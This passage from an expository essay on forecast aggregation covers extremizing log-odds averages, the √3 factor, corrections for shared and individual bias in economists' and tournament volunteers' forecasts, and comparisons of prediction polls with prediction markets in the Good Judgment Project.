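| None | 4.24 | 99% |

The last figure is higher than the earlier 93% because the three separate fifths here make up 60% of everything that will decide the event.

The ideal amount of extremizing also varies by chance from question to question. On some questions the group's average is on the wrong side of 50%, and the ideal factor is negative. But Satopää and colleagues prove that if forecasters differ in how much they know, the ideal factor is above 1 more often than not. A small push away from 50% is therefore more likely to help than to hurt, but this result does not support a large one.

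Unusually, the model doesn't need any resolved questions. Well-informed people tend to give forecasts far from 50%, and people with the same information tend to give similar forecasts, so the analyst can estimate δ and λ from the forecasts on a single event. Satopää and colleagues tried this on 44 superforecasters' answers to 123 questions from the second year of the tournament, with 17 to 34 forecasts on each question. The simple average had a Brier score of 0.132, the log-odds average 0.128 and the overlap model 0.123. Always stating the base rate would have scored 0.152. Only 23 of the events happened, so the 0.005 difference is weak evidence that the overlap model beats the log-odds average, and the researchers present the test as a demonstration.

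The model explains why teams that share their research need little extremizing. Superforecasters knew a lot and worked in groups, so each knew little that the others did not. The model also suggests extremizing more when a group is large and diverse. If the overlap in information stays the same, better-informed people should need more extremizing, but in the tournament data self-rated experts needed less. Satopää and colleagues attribute this to experts having more information in common, which is plausible, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the result.

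Ernst, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Bayesian aggregation of two forecasts in the partial information framework*, worked out a rule for two forecasters whose overlap is unknown. They assume that each uses half of all the information and that every degree of overlap, from none to complete, is equally likely beforehand. If p is the higher forecast, q is the lower one and they add up to more than 100%, the combined probability is

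(p + 2q − 1) / (2q)

Two forecasts of 70% give 79%, and forecasts of 80% and 60% give 83%, which is higher than either.

All these results assume that the forecasters are calibrated. Satopää and colleagues say they deliberately set bias aside as a separate problem, so the model cannot detect when a group of forecasters is biased in the same direction.

### The logit aggregator

A more practical approach is to ignore where the underconfidence comes from and estimate its size from past questions. The formula that Satopää, Baron and colleagues proposed in 2014 assumes that each person's stated log odds are the right value divided by a, plus noise:

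stated log odds = (right log odds) / a + noise

If the noise follows a bell curve with the same spread for everyone, the best estimate of the right value is the mean of the stated log odds multiplied by a. The analyst extremizes the average in this way, using the a that would have given the best results on resolved questions. Satopää and colleagues describe the method as robust against overfitting because it fits only one number.

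They tested it on more than 1,300 people's forecasts of 69 geopolitical events. It had a better Brier score than the simple average, the median and two more elaborate formulas, one of which also extremizes. The log-odds average without extremizing also beat the simple average and the median, so part of the gain came from changing the scale. The formula worked well even though the researchers found that their assumptions about how forecasts are distributed were wrong for the real data, as *Aggregating forecasts*, an online discussion of the paper, points out.

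With only 69 events, the researchers could narrow the best factor only to between 1.161 and 3.921. A log-odds average of 70% becomes 73% with the lower factor and 97% with the higher one. The data therefore support some extremizing but leave the amount uncertain, and an analyst who picks the best value in hindsight may be fitting noise.

### Where √3 comes from

A factor chosen by theory would avoid that risk. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for the factor that does best in the worst case, when the analyst does not know how the experts' information overlaps. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), describes this as a setting where an adversary chooses what the experts know.

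The analyst must estimate a quantity, such as next year's economic growth, from the forecasts of k calibrated experts. The analyst also knows the prior, the value to expect without any forecasts. In the paper's example, growth has averaged 3%, and three models forecast 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. Their average is 1.3%, which is 1.7 points below the prior. Extremizing moves the estimate further from the prior. For three experts the paper's factor is 1.41, which widens the gap to 2.4 points and gives an estimate of 0.6%.

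They measure a method by the share of the possible improvement that it achieves. A share of 0 means that the result is no better than the prior, and a share of 1 means that it is as good as a forecast from someone who knew everything that all the experts know. If the analyst multiplies the average's distance from the prior by d, the share is

2ds − d²(s − D)

where s is the share that a typical expert achieves alone and D is the mean squared distance between the experts' forecasts and their average, in the same units. With d = 1 this is s + D, so the average beats a typical expert by exactly as much as the experts disagree. Raising d slightly above 1 always helps if there is any disagreement, and the ideal d would be s/(s − D).

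The analyst doesn't know s or D, and without some restriction on them no method can guarantee anything. Suppose one expert sees one coin toss, another sees a second, and they must forecast whether the results differ. Both always say 50%, even though together they know the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases by assuming "projective substitutes", which roughly means that each extra piece of information is worth less the more the analyst already has. Under this condition, experts can't both know little individually and agree closely. The guarantee for each factor d is its performance under the worst remaining combination of s and D, and the d with the best guarantee grows with the number of experts.

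| Experts | Factor | Share guaranteed by a randomly chosen expert | By the average | By the extremized average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 1.58 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

For large groups the factor approaches √3, or about 1.73. The guaranteed share is then about 2.60/k, compared with 1.87/k for the plain average. No method that ignores the prior can guarantee more than 2/k. Too much extremizing loses the advantage, since with a factor of 2 the guarantee from the same argument is only 2/k.

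The guarantee is 39% better than the average's, but for a hundred experts it is still only 2.6% of the possible improvement, because the worst case is so unfavourable. Neyman and Roughgarden also prove that no fixed factor can guarantee more than about 4/k of the possible improvement for a large group of k experts, since a factor that suits independent evidence is far too high for experts who all know the same thing. A factor of √3 is therefore a cautious default for an analyst with no data, but there is no reason to think it is the best value for any particular group.

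### A test on Metaculus

The theorem concerns squared errors in a quantity. Its proof does not cover log odds, which is what people usually multiply by √3 when they work with probabilities. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, tested whether √3 works for log odds anyway, using 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts. In the results below, recent forecasts get more weight, as they do on the website.

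| Combination | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.121 |
| Log-odds average | 0.116 |
| Log-odds average, extremized by 1.55, the best factor in hindsight | 0.111 |
| Log-odds average, extremized by Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.111 |

The theoretical factor did as well as one that Sevilla had fitted to the same questions. Weighting recent forecasts more heavily had already improved the log-odds average's score by 11%, from 0.130, and extremizing improved it by about another 4%. Measuring distance from the questions' base rate of 36% instead of from 50% lowered the score further, to 0.106. In an earlier comparison on 847 Metaculus questions, extremizing by a larger factor, 2.5, left the Brier score almost unchanged and worsened the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more severely.

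Sevilla recommends the theoretical factor only tentatively, and reports that Neyman would prefer analysts to estimate it from data. In a comment on the post, one of the two theorists suspected that a better rule would extremize less when forecasts are close together, because agreement suggests shared information. The AI forecasting system in the previous section does nearly the opposite, pulling its estimate harder towards a base rate the more its forecasts disagree. That makes sense if disagreement is mostly noise, as it may be when one system answers the same question several times, but not if forecasters disagree because they know different things.

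### Extremizing does not remove shared optimism

A factor can only stretch or shrink the distance from 50%. It corrects underconfidence but leaves shared optimism in place, because optimism adds the same amount to every forecast. *Extremizing with the logistic model* derives the factor by assuming that forecasters state only a fraction of the right log odds. If they state 58%, for example, the factor is √3. The paper notes that an additive bias does not lead to the same result.

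Suppose a group's average is underconfident in this way and is also too high by 0.4 in log odds, the shared bias from the first section. Extremizing by √3 alone gives the third column below. Then subtracting 0.69 (0.4 × √3) gives the last column.

| Right probability | Group's average | Slope only | Slope and intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 33% | 20% |
| 50% | 60% | 67% | 50% |
| 80% | 77% | 89% | 80% |

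The slope alone moves the first forecast towards the right value and the other two away from it. The expected Brier score, averaged over the three, is slightly worse than with no correction. No other factor can solve the problem either, since only a factor of zero would turn the average of 60% into the 50% it has to be.

The remedy is to fit an intercept as well as a slope to the average, as in the straight-line correction for individual forecasters. Baron and colleagues mention this version but left the intercept out because some of their questions had no natural "yes" side. When questions do have a consistent direction, fitting the intercept improves accuracy after fairly few of them. With a shared bias of 0.4 and questions close to 50–50, the error from estimating the intercept offsets the gain from correcting the bias at about 25 questions. At 100 questions, the correction removes a net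 three-quarters of the squared error that the bias causes.

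## Whether each forecaster needs a separate correction

One correction fitted to the average forecast can remove a bias that the whole panel shares. Separate corrections help only if forecasters also differ in lasting ways, so that someone who was more optimistic than the panel last year will probably be so again this year. The differences must also be large enough to matter after averaging.

### Economists who stay above the consensus

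Economic surveys have the longest records of the same people forecasting the same things. Since 1989 the firm Consensus Economics has asked banks, companies and research institutes every month for their forecasts of growth and inflation in the current year and the next, so each forecaster can give 24 forecasts for any one year. Batchelor (2007), in *Forecaster Behaviour and Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested whether the regular forecasters in each G7 country had different average errors after removing the effect of each year. A year ahead, the differences were statistically significant at the 5% level in every country except France for growth and Canada for inflation, which narrowly missed. In the United States, the differences in growth forecasts were still present three months before the end of the period and disappeared only in the last month.

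Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do forecasters disagree?*, measured this persistence in the US forecasts from 1991 to 2008. They sorted each year's forecasters into thirds by how optimistic they were about growth. For forecasts up to a year ahead, 63% of the most optimistic third and 45% of the most pessimistic third were in the same third the following year. Without lasting differences, both figures would be about 33%. For forecasts 13 to 24 months ahead, both figures were above 50%.

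These figures also show that much of the difference does not last. If forecasters' positions follow a bell curve, a repeat rate of 45% implies a correlation of about 0.3 between one year and the next, and a rate of 63% implies about 0.65. An analyst who knows only that an economist was half a point above the consensus last year should expect a gap of 0.15 to 0.33 points this year, so subtracting the full half point would overcorrect.

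Lasting optimism had almost no effect on accuracy. In the same 14 tests, seven for growth and seven for inflation, Batchelor found a significant difference in accuracy between forecasters only for British inflation. Economic surprises are much larger than the biases, so the optimists come closest in some years and the pessimists in others. Suppose the surprises have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and one forecaster is always 0.3 points too high. That forecaster's typical error is 1.53 points, compared with 1.50 for an unbiased colleague. Weights based on accuracy would be almost the same for both, but comparing their forecasts over a few years would reveal the 0.3-point gap.

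*All forecasters are not the same* (2021) reports that some participants in the European Central Bank's survey forecast relatively well in calm periods and others in volatile ones. If biases vary in the same way, a correction fitted in calm periods could fail in volatile ones.

### Misjudgment or marketing

The simplest explanation is that some economists have a mistaken view of what is normal. News about the economy loses its value quickly, and by Patton and Timmermann's estimates less than a third of today's signal still matters 24 months later. Yet forecasters disagree most two years ahead, when the average spread of their growth forecasts was 0.42 points, compared with 0.07 in the final month. Patton and Timmermann conclude that forecasters differ mainly in their prior beliefs or their models. Someone who thinks the economy normally grows by 3%, when the others think 2.5%, will forecast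 above the consensus most years.

Batchelor thinks incentives are a better explanation. Many forecasters sell their work, and because their product is a number, they can distinguish it only by making it high or low. A reputation for optimism or pessimism works like a brand. Some clients may also prefer a forecast that supports their case, and an economist who has written a book predicting collapse has to stay pessimistic for years to keep selling it. Because growth is so hard to predict, forecasters lose little accuracy by keeping their forecasts in line with their reputation.

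Other theories of incentives do not predict a lasting bias in one direction. In a model by Laster, Bennett and Geoum, some customers notice only who won the latest contest, so forecasters move away from the consensus to improve their chance of being the most accurate. In a model by Ottaviani and Sørensen, forecasters share the prize with others who gave similar numbers, which also pushes them away from the consensus. Both models predict that forecasts will be too spread out. However, they also predict that each forecaster will exaggerate upwards in some years and downwards in others, whereas Batchelor's optimists were optimistic year after year.

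Anonymous surveys offer a partial test of the branding explanation. Consensus Economics publishes forecasters' names, but the US Survey of Professional Forecasters identifies them only by number, so they have little to gain from a public image. Clements (2022), in *Forecaster efficiency, accuracy and disagreement*, found that forecasters who were far from the consensus in the first half of 1990–2017 tended to be far from it in the second half too. This evidence is indirect because Clements measured how far forecasters were from the consensus, not whether they were above or below it, but it suggests that publicity is not the whole explanation.

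An analyst can correct a lasting bias without knowing its cause, unless the forecaster reacts to the correction. An economist who wants to publish an optimistic number can add an extra half point if he knows the analyst will subtract one. The cause also affects whether the results for economists apply to tournaments. The volunteers in the Good Judgment Project had no clients. According to Satopää and colleagues, they received $150 for regular participation, regardless of accuracy, and leaderboards displayed the 20 best Brier scores. A leaderboard might encourage bold forecasts, but it gives nobody a reason to forecast too high every time.

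Tournament researchers have measured persistent skill in individual forecasters much more thoroughly than persistent optimism. Satopää and colleagues estimated biases for groups of forecasters because most people gave only one forecast per question. The most direct evidence on correcting each forecaster separately comes from a different team in the IARPA programme.

### The direct test

Turner and colleagues (2014) used forecasts from 1,401 volunteers on a public website, who answered whichever questions they liked. They chose 176 resolved yes-or-no questions that all asked whether something would happen by a certain date, such as whether Greece would default on its debt in July 2011. They left out questions about whether a situation would continue and about events that could happen on only one day, such as one film earning more than another on its opening weekend. "Yes" therefore always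 meant a change from the status quo.

Turner and colleagues made all their corrections with the straight line in log odds, using both an intercept and a slope. They tried one line for everybody and a hierarchical model with a separate line for each person. They fitted the lines on nine-tenths of the questions, forecast the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had forecast every question. Before fitting, they replaced forecasts of 0% and 100% with 0.1% and 99.9%.

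| Method | Brier score | Improvement on the simple average |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | about 0.153 | |
| Separate rules, then average the probabilities | 0.141 | 8% |
| Common rule, then average the probabilities | 0.123 | 19.7% |
| Simple average, then one rule | 0.120 | 21.9% |
| Common rule, then average the log odds | 0.112 | 26.7% |
| Separate rules, then average the log odds | 0.110 | 28.2% |

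Turner and colleagues concluded that it is best to correct the individual forecasts first and then average them in log odds. But when every forecaster gets the same rule, correcting before or after a log-odds average gives the same answer. The improvement from 21.9% to 26.7% therefore comes from averaging in log odds, not from correcting forecasters individually. Giving each forecaster a separate correction accounts only for the last step, from 26.7% to 28.2%, or 0.002 in the Brier score. That is small compared with the uncertainty in the results, since the improvement from recalibrating the simple average ranged from 8.8% to 35.4% when the researchers resampled the questions.

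The separate rules also did worse than the common rule on 131 of the 176 questions. They can still have the better average if they gained a lot on the other 45. The separate rules probably show this pattern because they gave less extreme forecasts. Suppose the common rule gives an event 5% and the separate rules give it 8%. The separate rules then score 0.004 worse if the event does not happen and 0.056 better if it does. Most of the events did not happen, so the separate rules would do slightly worse on most questions and much better on a few. Turner and colleagues decided that the gain did not justify the extra complexity.

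Correcting each forecaster separately and then averaging the probabilities gave an improvement of only 8%, probably for a related reason. The hierarchical model fitted each person's rule to that person's own forecasts. This makes individuals better calibrated, but the average of calibrated probabilities is too cautious. The common rules avoided this problem because Turner and colleagues fitted them to make the combined forecast match the outcomes.

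### Why separate rules added so little

The volunteers seem to have shared most of their bias. The common rule that worked best in log odds had an intercept of −0.70 and a slope of 1.16. It turns a forecast of 60% into 44%, 50% into 33% and 20% into 9%. The volunteers expected far more change than happened, and a single rule could remove most of that error.

A laboratory experiment by Brown and Steyvers, which Turner and colleagues cite, suggests that this tendency is common. People saw a series of stimuli, each produced by one of four sources, and the source of one stimulus was also the most likely source of the next. Of the 63 participants, 48 estimated more switching between sources when they predicted the next stimulus than when they judged which source had produced the current one.

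Economists can also share a bias. Batchelor found that their average forecast of Italian growth two years ahead was 1.2 percentage points too high. He attributed this to forecasters being slow to learn that the country's normal growth rate had fallen. Averaging largely cancelled the lasting differences between individual forecasters but did not remove the error they shared.

Short records also limit what separate rules can do. Two of the volunteers whose estimates Turner and colleagues plotted had answered only one question each, and the model gave them nearly the group's rule. Among those with longer records, one person's low forecasts needed raising and high ones lowering, two others needed the opposite, and a fourth was already well calibrated.

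The number of questions a person answers limits how well an analyst can estimate that person's bias. In the Good Judgment data that Satopää and colleagues analysed, the median forecaster answered 36 questions over two years, and a quarter answered 14 or fewer. If individual biases have the illustrative spread from the first section, β = 0.6, and each event has a 20% chance of happening, the best shrunken correction based on 36 questions removes about two-thirds of the expected squared error due to a person's individual bias. With 14 questions, it removes 45%.

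The third reason is the size of the panel. In the error formula from the first section, individual biases add β²/n to the expected squared error of an average of n forecasts, so separate corrections for optimism can remove at most this amount, even if the analyst knows everyone's bias exactly. The table uses the same illustrative values as before, with a shared bias of 0.4 and noise of 0.8. The last column gives the largest possible gain from separate corrections on questions with a 50% probability.

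| Forecasters | Squared error, uncorrected | After removing shared bias | After removing individual biases too | Largest Brier gain from the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.360 | 0.200 | 0.128 | 0.0045 |
| 10 | 0.260 | 0.100 | 0.064 | 0.0023 |
| 50 | 0.180 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.0005 |
| 500 | 0.162 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |

With five forecasters, removing individual biases helps nearly half as much as removing the shared bias. With five hundred, it makes almost no difference, and big tournaments are closer to that size. In the Good Judgment data, the median question had 693 forecasters and the least popular had 212.

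If a panel's members never change, correcting its average forecast can work as well as correcting each forecaster separately. Separate corrections are therefore most useful for small panels whose members come and go.

### The reply from those who favour separate corrections

Supporters of separate corrections can object that the test by Turner and colleagues put this method at a disadvantage, because the hierarchical model corrected each person's forecasts but left their average too cautious. The obvious remedy is to correct each person's forecasts, average them, and then recalibrate the average. Turner and colleagues listed this option among their research questions, but none of their five models included it.

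Their model also learned about each person only by comparing forecasts with outcomes. Comparing people with one another takes far fewer questions, and the economists' persistent positions relative to the consensus suggest that such comparisons can detect lasting differences between forecasters.

The formula also leaves out differences in slope between forecasters. Each slope acts as a weight on that forecaster's forecasts, so fitting slopes separately can improve the average even in a large panel. But Turner and colleagues' separate rules included slopes, and the total gain was still small.

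A question with many forecasters in total can also have few on any given day. The Good Judgment questions received about 13.5 forecasts a day on average, so an analyst who averages only the current day's forecasts to stay up to date has a panel of about 13, with different members every day. With β = 0.6, individual biases then add 0.027 to the expected squared error, compared with 0.0005 for an average of 693 people. A ministry or company that consults five analysts has an even smaller panel.

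With longer records, separate corrections do improve individual forecasts. Clements studied the 50 economists who had answered the US survey most often, who averaged 55 forecasts each for every variable and horizon. Each person's correction was an intercept and a slope. After a person's first ten forecasts, it used only information available at the time. The corrections reduced the mean absolute error by about 5%, and the least accurate forecasters gained the most. But part of this gain would disappear in an average. The corrections also reduced disagreement about current-quarter growth by 18%, which suggests that they removed some errors that averaging would have cancelled.

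To settle the question, researchers would need people who each answered many of the same questions, with "yes" always meaning a change. They could fit the correction rules on one year's forecasts and score them on the next year's, which would also show whether individual optimism lasts. They could then draw random panels of 5, 10 and 50 people and compare a common rule with separate rules, recalibrating the average in both cases.

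Drawing many panels is important because the gain from separate corrections is small. Even if these corrections removed every individual bias, a single panel of five would need nearly 900 questions with a probability of 50% before the expected gain of 0.0045 was twice its standard error. Averaging over many panels from the same pool cancels most of this chance variation, because some panels lean high and others low on the same questions.

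Much of the necessary data may already exist. About a quarter of the forecasters Satopää and colleagues studied, nearly 600 people, answered at least 90 of the 166 questions. They are probably keener than the typical volunteer, and their biases may be smaller. The test would still estimate β, on which most of the argument depends. If β is 0.3 instead of 0.6, the largest possible gain for a panel of five falls from 0.0045 to about 0.001.

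## What weighting and recalibration each added in the geopolitical tournaments

The Good Judgment Project combined its volunteers' forecasts by dropping the older ones, giving more weight to people with good track records and then extremizing the average, rather than correcting each volunteer individually. It also randomly assigned volunteers to either a prediction market or a "prediction poll", in which they stated probabilities, so its data show how well the method did against markets, a strong rival. Later studies separated what each step contributed.

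### Polls against markets

In a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays, for example, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 60 cents implies a probability of 60%. A trader who thinks the probability is 70% can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Market prices give some traders' views more weight than others, since successful traders have more money to bet and the latest trades set the price.

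Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues reported the experiment in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). More than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons. The project ranked the traders, who used play money, by earnings. It ranked the others, who stated probabilities alone or in teams of up to 15, by Brier score. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the comparison left out the superforecasters.

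In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. But the team polls beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better past performance, then recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest early in long questions. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov put the reduction in error at 10% to 20%.

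This comparison was a fair test of two whole systems, but it does not isolate the effect of the statistical methods. The online review *Research summary prediction polling* notes that some of the poll forecasters worked in teams, while none of the traders did.

Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, removed that difference by using the same people for both methods. In the tournament's third year, 535 randomly assigned traders had to state their probability for an event before each order. They had all seen the same prices, so a gap in accuracy could not come from a different mix of people or different information. Dana and colleagues used only the latest fifth of the stated probabilities. They gave each person a weight from 0.1 to 1 based on past accuracy and raised it to the fourth power, so the top weight counted about 11 times as much as one halfway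 up the scale. They then extremized with a factor of 2, which turns 70% into 84%. They had chosen all these settings using other people's forecasts from an earlier year. The scores cover 113 yes-or-no questions and use Brier's original scale, from 0 to 2.

| Combination | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Stated probabilities, full method | 0.210 |
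| Full method and market price together | 0.210 |

The full method's score was 26% lower than the simple average's. The method's lead over the market price could easily be luck (p = 0.15). The combination's lead was equally large but statistically significant, because it varied less from question to question. The traders' stated probabilities evidently contained information that their trades had not added to the price.

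### The bias-information-noise model

These scores measure the combined effect of recency, weighting and extremizing. To find out how a method improves forecasts, Satopää and colleagues built a model with a separate number for each of the three kinds of error in their coin game. Their model extends the model of partly overlapping information, in which many small pieces of evidence determine whether the event happens.

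Let Z be the total of all that evidence, scaled to have a variance of 1. The event happens if Z is above zero. The mean of Z, written m, depends on the base rate. If 20% of such events happen, m is −0.84, because a fifth of a bell curve centred there lies above zero. A forecaster's reading of the evidence, X, also follows a bell curve, with

mean of X = m + μ

covariance of X and Z = γ

variance of X = γ + δ

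Here μ is the bias, which is positive for an optimist. The information γ runs from 0 for someone who knows nothing relevant to 1 for someone who knows everything. The noise δ is the variation in X that has nothing to do with the event. The forecaster is unaware of the bias and the noise, and so treats X as the best estimate of Z, with an error of variance 1 − γ. The stated probability is

p = Φ( X / √(1 − γ) )

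The model has to assume that people are unaware of their own bias and noise. If they knew about them, they would allow for them, and their forecasts would look the same as those of an unbiased, noise-free person with information γ²/(γ + δ), where γ is their own information and δ is their noise. For example, someone with information of 0.3 and noise of 0.5 who allowed for both bias and noise would be indistinguishable from an unbiased person with information of about 0.11 and no noise.

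These equations give an average stated probability of Φ( (m + μ) / √(1 + δ) ). The table shows this average and the expected Brier score, on the usual scale from 0 to 1, for four imaginary forecasters who all have information of 0.3. The base rate is 20%.

| Forecaster | Bias μ | Noise δ | Average forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither biased nor noisy | 0 | 0 | 20% | 0.134 |
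| Biased | 0.3 | 0 | 29% | 0.144 |
| Noisy | 0 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.177 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.5 | 33% | 0.201 |

Someone who always said 20% would score 0.160, so the noisy forecaster does worse than a person with no information. Noise also raises the average forecast from 20% to 25%, even without bias, because it pulls average probabilities towards 50%. A group that overestimates change on average may therefore be partly noisy and partly optimistic.

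Suppose a method turns the last forecaster into the first, improving the score by 0.067. Removing bias lowers the score by 0.024 if done before removing noise, but by only 0.010 if done after. Satopää and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each contribution over all possible orders. It attributes 0.017 of the improvement to removing bias and 0.050 to removing noise.

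The model was first applied to the tournament's training, teamwork and selection of superforecasters. All three worked mainly by reducing noise, even the training, which was meant to reduce bias. *Research summary prediction polling* attributes roughly half of the improvement to less noise and a quarter each to less bias and more information.

### What each step did

In their second study, Satopää and colleagues treated each method of combining forecasts as another forecaster and compared its bias, information and noise with those of the individual forecasters. They used yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days, and forecasts made up to 60 days before a question resolved.

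They started from the average on the probit scale, the close relative of log odds, and tried three additions. Recency keeps only some fraction of the latest forecasts. Weighting uses past accuracy and frequency of updating. Recalibration applies a straight line to the average:

combined forecast = Φ( a + c × average )

Here a is the intercept and c is the slope. The researchers tested all seven combinations of the three additions, forecasting each question with settings fitted to the other questions.

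Recalibration alone did as well as or better than the combinations that added other steps, except that those combinations gained slightly more information. When recency, weighting and recalibration were all used, recalibration accounted for nearly all of the reduction in bias and most of the gain in information. Recency and weighting accounted for most of the noise reduction, in about equal shares. With only two fitted parameters, recalibration made up for the simple average's two weaknesses, added bias and lost information.

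This result is weaker evidence against weighting than it seems, because Satopää and colleagues capped the power on past accuracy at 1. A person with an accuracy of 0.95 could therefore get at most 1.12 times the weight of a person with 0.85, whereas Dana and colleagues' weights differed by factors of ten or more. The study by Satopää and colleagues shows that mild accuracy weights add little once an analyst recalibrates, but not how much steep ones would add.

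In this model, moving an underconfident average away from 50% counts as a gain in information because the forecasts then vary more in step with the outcomes. But recalibration applies the same rule to every average, so it does not help distinguish events that the crowd could not already tell apart. As long as the slope is positive, it also keeps the averages in the same order. If the crowd gives one event 30% and another 40%, the second still gets the higher probability afterwards.

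Recalibration also seems to have added noise to forecasts made long before the outcome, most clearly for untrained teams, which had the least data. Satopää and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the fitted line followed chance patterns in the past questions. They suggest pulling the intercept and slope towards the values that leave forecasts unchanged. Superforecasters needed only plain averaging until shortly before a question resolved, probably because they had shared most of what they knew and their remaining disagreements were mostly noise.

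Methods that need no track records can also do more than reduce noise. Satopää's regularized Bayesian aggregator, for example, treats part of a crowd's disagreement as noise and part as a sign that people know different things, so it usually extremizes the average. About half its gain came from noise reduction. With five forecasters it did as well as the best plain average, but it did worse when nearly the whole crowd came from one team, because it treated some of the leftover noise as knowledge. The two markets from the tournament's second year reduced all three kinds of error and beat every other method that needs no records. They gathered the most information, but the statistical methods removed slightly more noise and bias.

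### Elite crowds

Past performance can help more when an analyst uses it to choose the forecasters. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared superforecasters with the project's other volunteers on 136 questions from the fourth year, in both markets and team polls. The superforecaster crowds had 122 and 139 people, and the other crowds had more than 400 each.

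These markets differed from the ones in the 2017 experiment. In the earlier markets, a trader needed another trader to take the other side. A market with few participants could therefore stall. In the new ones, a computer program always offered to trade, at a price given by a formula that Robin Hanson proposed. In log odds, it amounts to

log odds of the price = (number of "yes" shares sold − number of "no" shares sold) / b

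With b = 250, as in the tournament, buying 100 "yes" shares raises the log odds by 0.4, which moves the price of a $100 contract from $50 to $59.87. In a randomized test on 147 questions the year before, the automated market scored 0.211 and the older type of market 0.245, on the scale from 0 to 2. The older type did worst on questions with few traders and soon after a question opened, which helps explain why the polls in the 2017 experiment gained most early in long questions.

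The fourth-year scores, on the same scale, were:

| Combination | Ordinary volunteers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team polls, simple average | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Team polls, full method | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Replacing ordinary teams with elite ones lowered the simple average's score by 0.062, much more than the full method lowered the score of either the ordinary teams (0.025) or the elite teams (0.010). With the full method, the difference between polls and markets was not significant, even though the weights gave the most accurate member of the ordinary teams about 16 times the influence of the median member.

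Atanasov and colleagues also split the scores into calibration and discrimination, the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that do not. With the full method, ordinary and elite polls were almost equally well calibrated, with errors of 0.008 and 0.009. They differed in discrimination, which was 0.37 for the ordinary polls and 0.44 for the elite ones. This is consistent with recalibration being unable to reorder forecasts. Once an average is well calibrated, further progress has to come from better-informed people or from giving them more weight.

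Recalibration still improved forecasts that nobody had yet recalibrated. Multiplying the log odds of the elite market's prices by 1.32, a value that also worked well for the previous year's market, lowered the market's score from 0.173 to 0.161. That closed about two-thirds of the gap between the market and the elite polls. The best factor in hindsight, 1.75, would have lowered the score to 0.158.

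The simple average of forecasts from just two elite teams, 24 to 28 people in total, had a mean score of 0.176, only 6% worse than all ten elite teams together. Each of the ten pairs that the researchers drew beat the full method applied to the ordinary teams' forecasts. But the elite forecasters were unusually keen people, who answered more than 70% of the questions and forecast each more than five times.

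The comparison of elite polls with elite markets also lacked random assignment, since most returning superforecasters chose where to work and 85 of 107 stayed with the polls. Identifying elite forecasters also requires a large pool. Among volunteers who were not promoted, rankings from one season to the next correlated at 0.38 in the polls and 0.20 in the markets. These figures are lower than the 0.65 for individual accuracy in Tetlock's book, partly because removing the best people each year narrows the differences among those who stay. Even so, superforecasters who had earned their status in a market did as well in the elite polls as those newly promoted from the polls.

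### Forecasting platforms today

Good Judgment sells forecasts made by superforecasters. Its *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares these forecasts with prices on Polymarket, a website where people bet real money, on whether four central banks would raise, hold or cut interest rates at their meetings. Over 1,756 daily forecasts, the superforecasters had a better average Brier score than Polymarket (0.135 against 0.159) and did better on 76% of the days. However, the company was testing its own product. Forecasts of the same meeting on successive days are also nearly identical, so there were far fewer than 1,756 independent tests.

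Market platforms use the price as the forecast, without recalibrating it. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) covers 1,141 markets that Hypermind ran over 12 years. Prices and observed frequencies differed by less than one percentage point on average, so a general recalibration would have almost nothing to correct. But this average pools all subjects, and optimism about some could offset pessimism about others. Metaculus, a website that collects stated probabilities, gave more weight to recent forecasts at the time of Sevilla's test. This weighting is one of the three steps in the Good Judgment Project's method.

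Real money may also affect whether polls or markets are more accurate. Atanasov acknowledged in Scientific American that nobody knew whether the tournament's markets would have been more accurate with strong financial incentives and thousands of traders instead of hundreds.

### Beyond six months

Across the four years, the median tournament question stayed open for 82 days, and only a quarter lasted more than 153. Within that range, the method carried over well to later years. Dana and colleagues took their settings from earlier years and still improved on the simple average, as did Atanasov and colleagues. Satopää and colleagues' results by time horizon are harder to use in practice because they counted days back from resolution. Many questions close early if the event happens, so an analyst making a live forecast does not know how many days are left.

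The intercept is probably the part of the method that transfers least well to other questions, because it depends on how often events happen, and most of the possible changes in these data did not happen. If a government has a constant 20% chance of falling in any three months, the chance that it falls within a year is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The common rule that Turner and colleagues fitted to short-term questions, with an intercept of −0.70 and a slope of 1.16, would turn a correct forecast of 59% into 43%. Forecasters may well overestimate the chance of change over a year too, but the tournament data are not enough to tell by how much.

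The slope has a similar problem, because extremizing helps when people know different things. Satopää and colleagues think this is rare for distant events, about which most people are equally ignorant. In 2011, for example, few had private knowledge of how the Syrian civil war would end. For long-range questions, they recommend giving forecasters the relevant base rates and then averaging their forecasts on the probit scale, without extremizing. They derived this advice from their model and did not test it on long-range questions.

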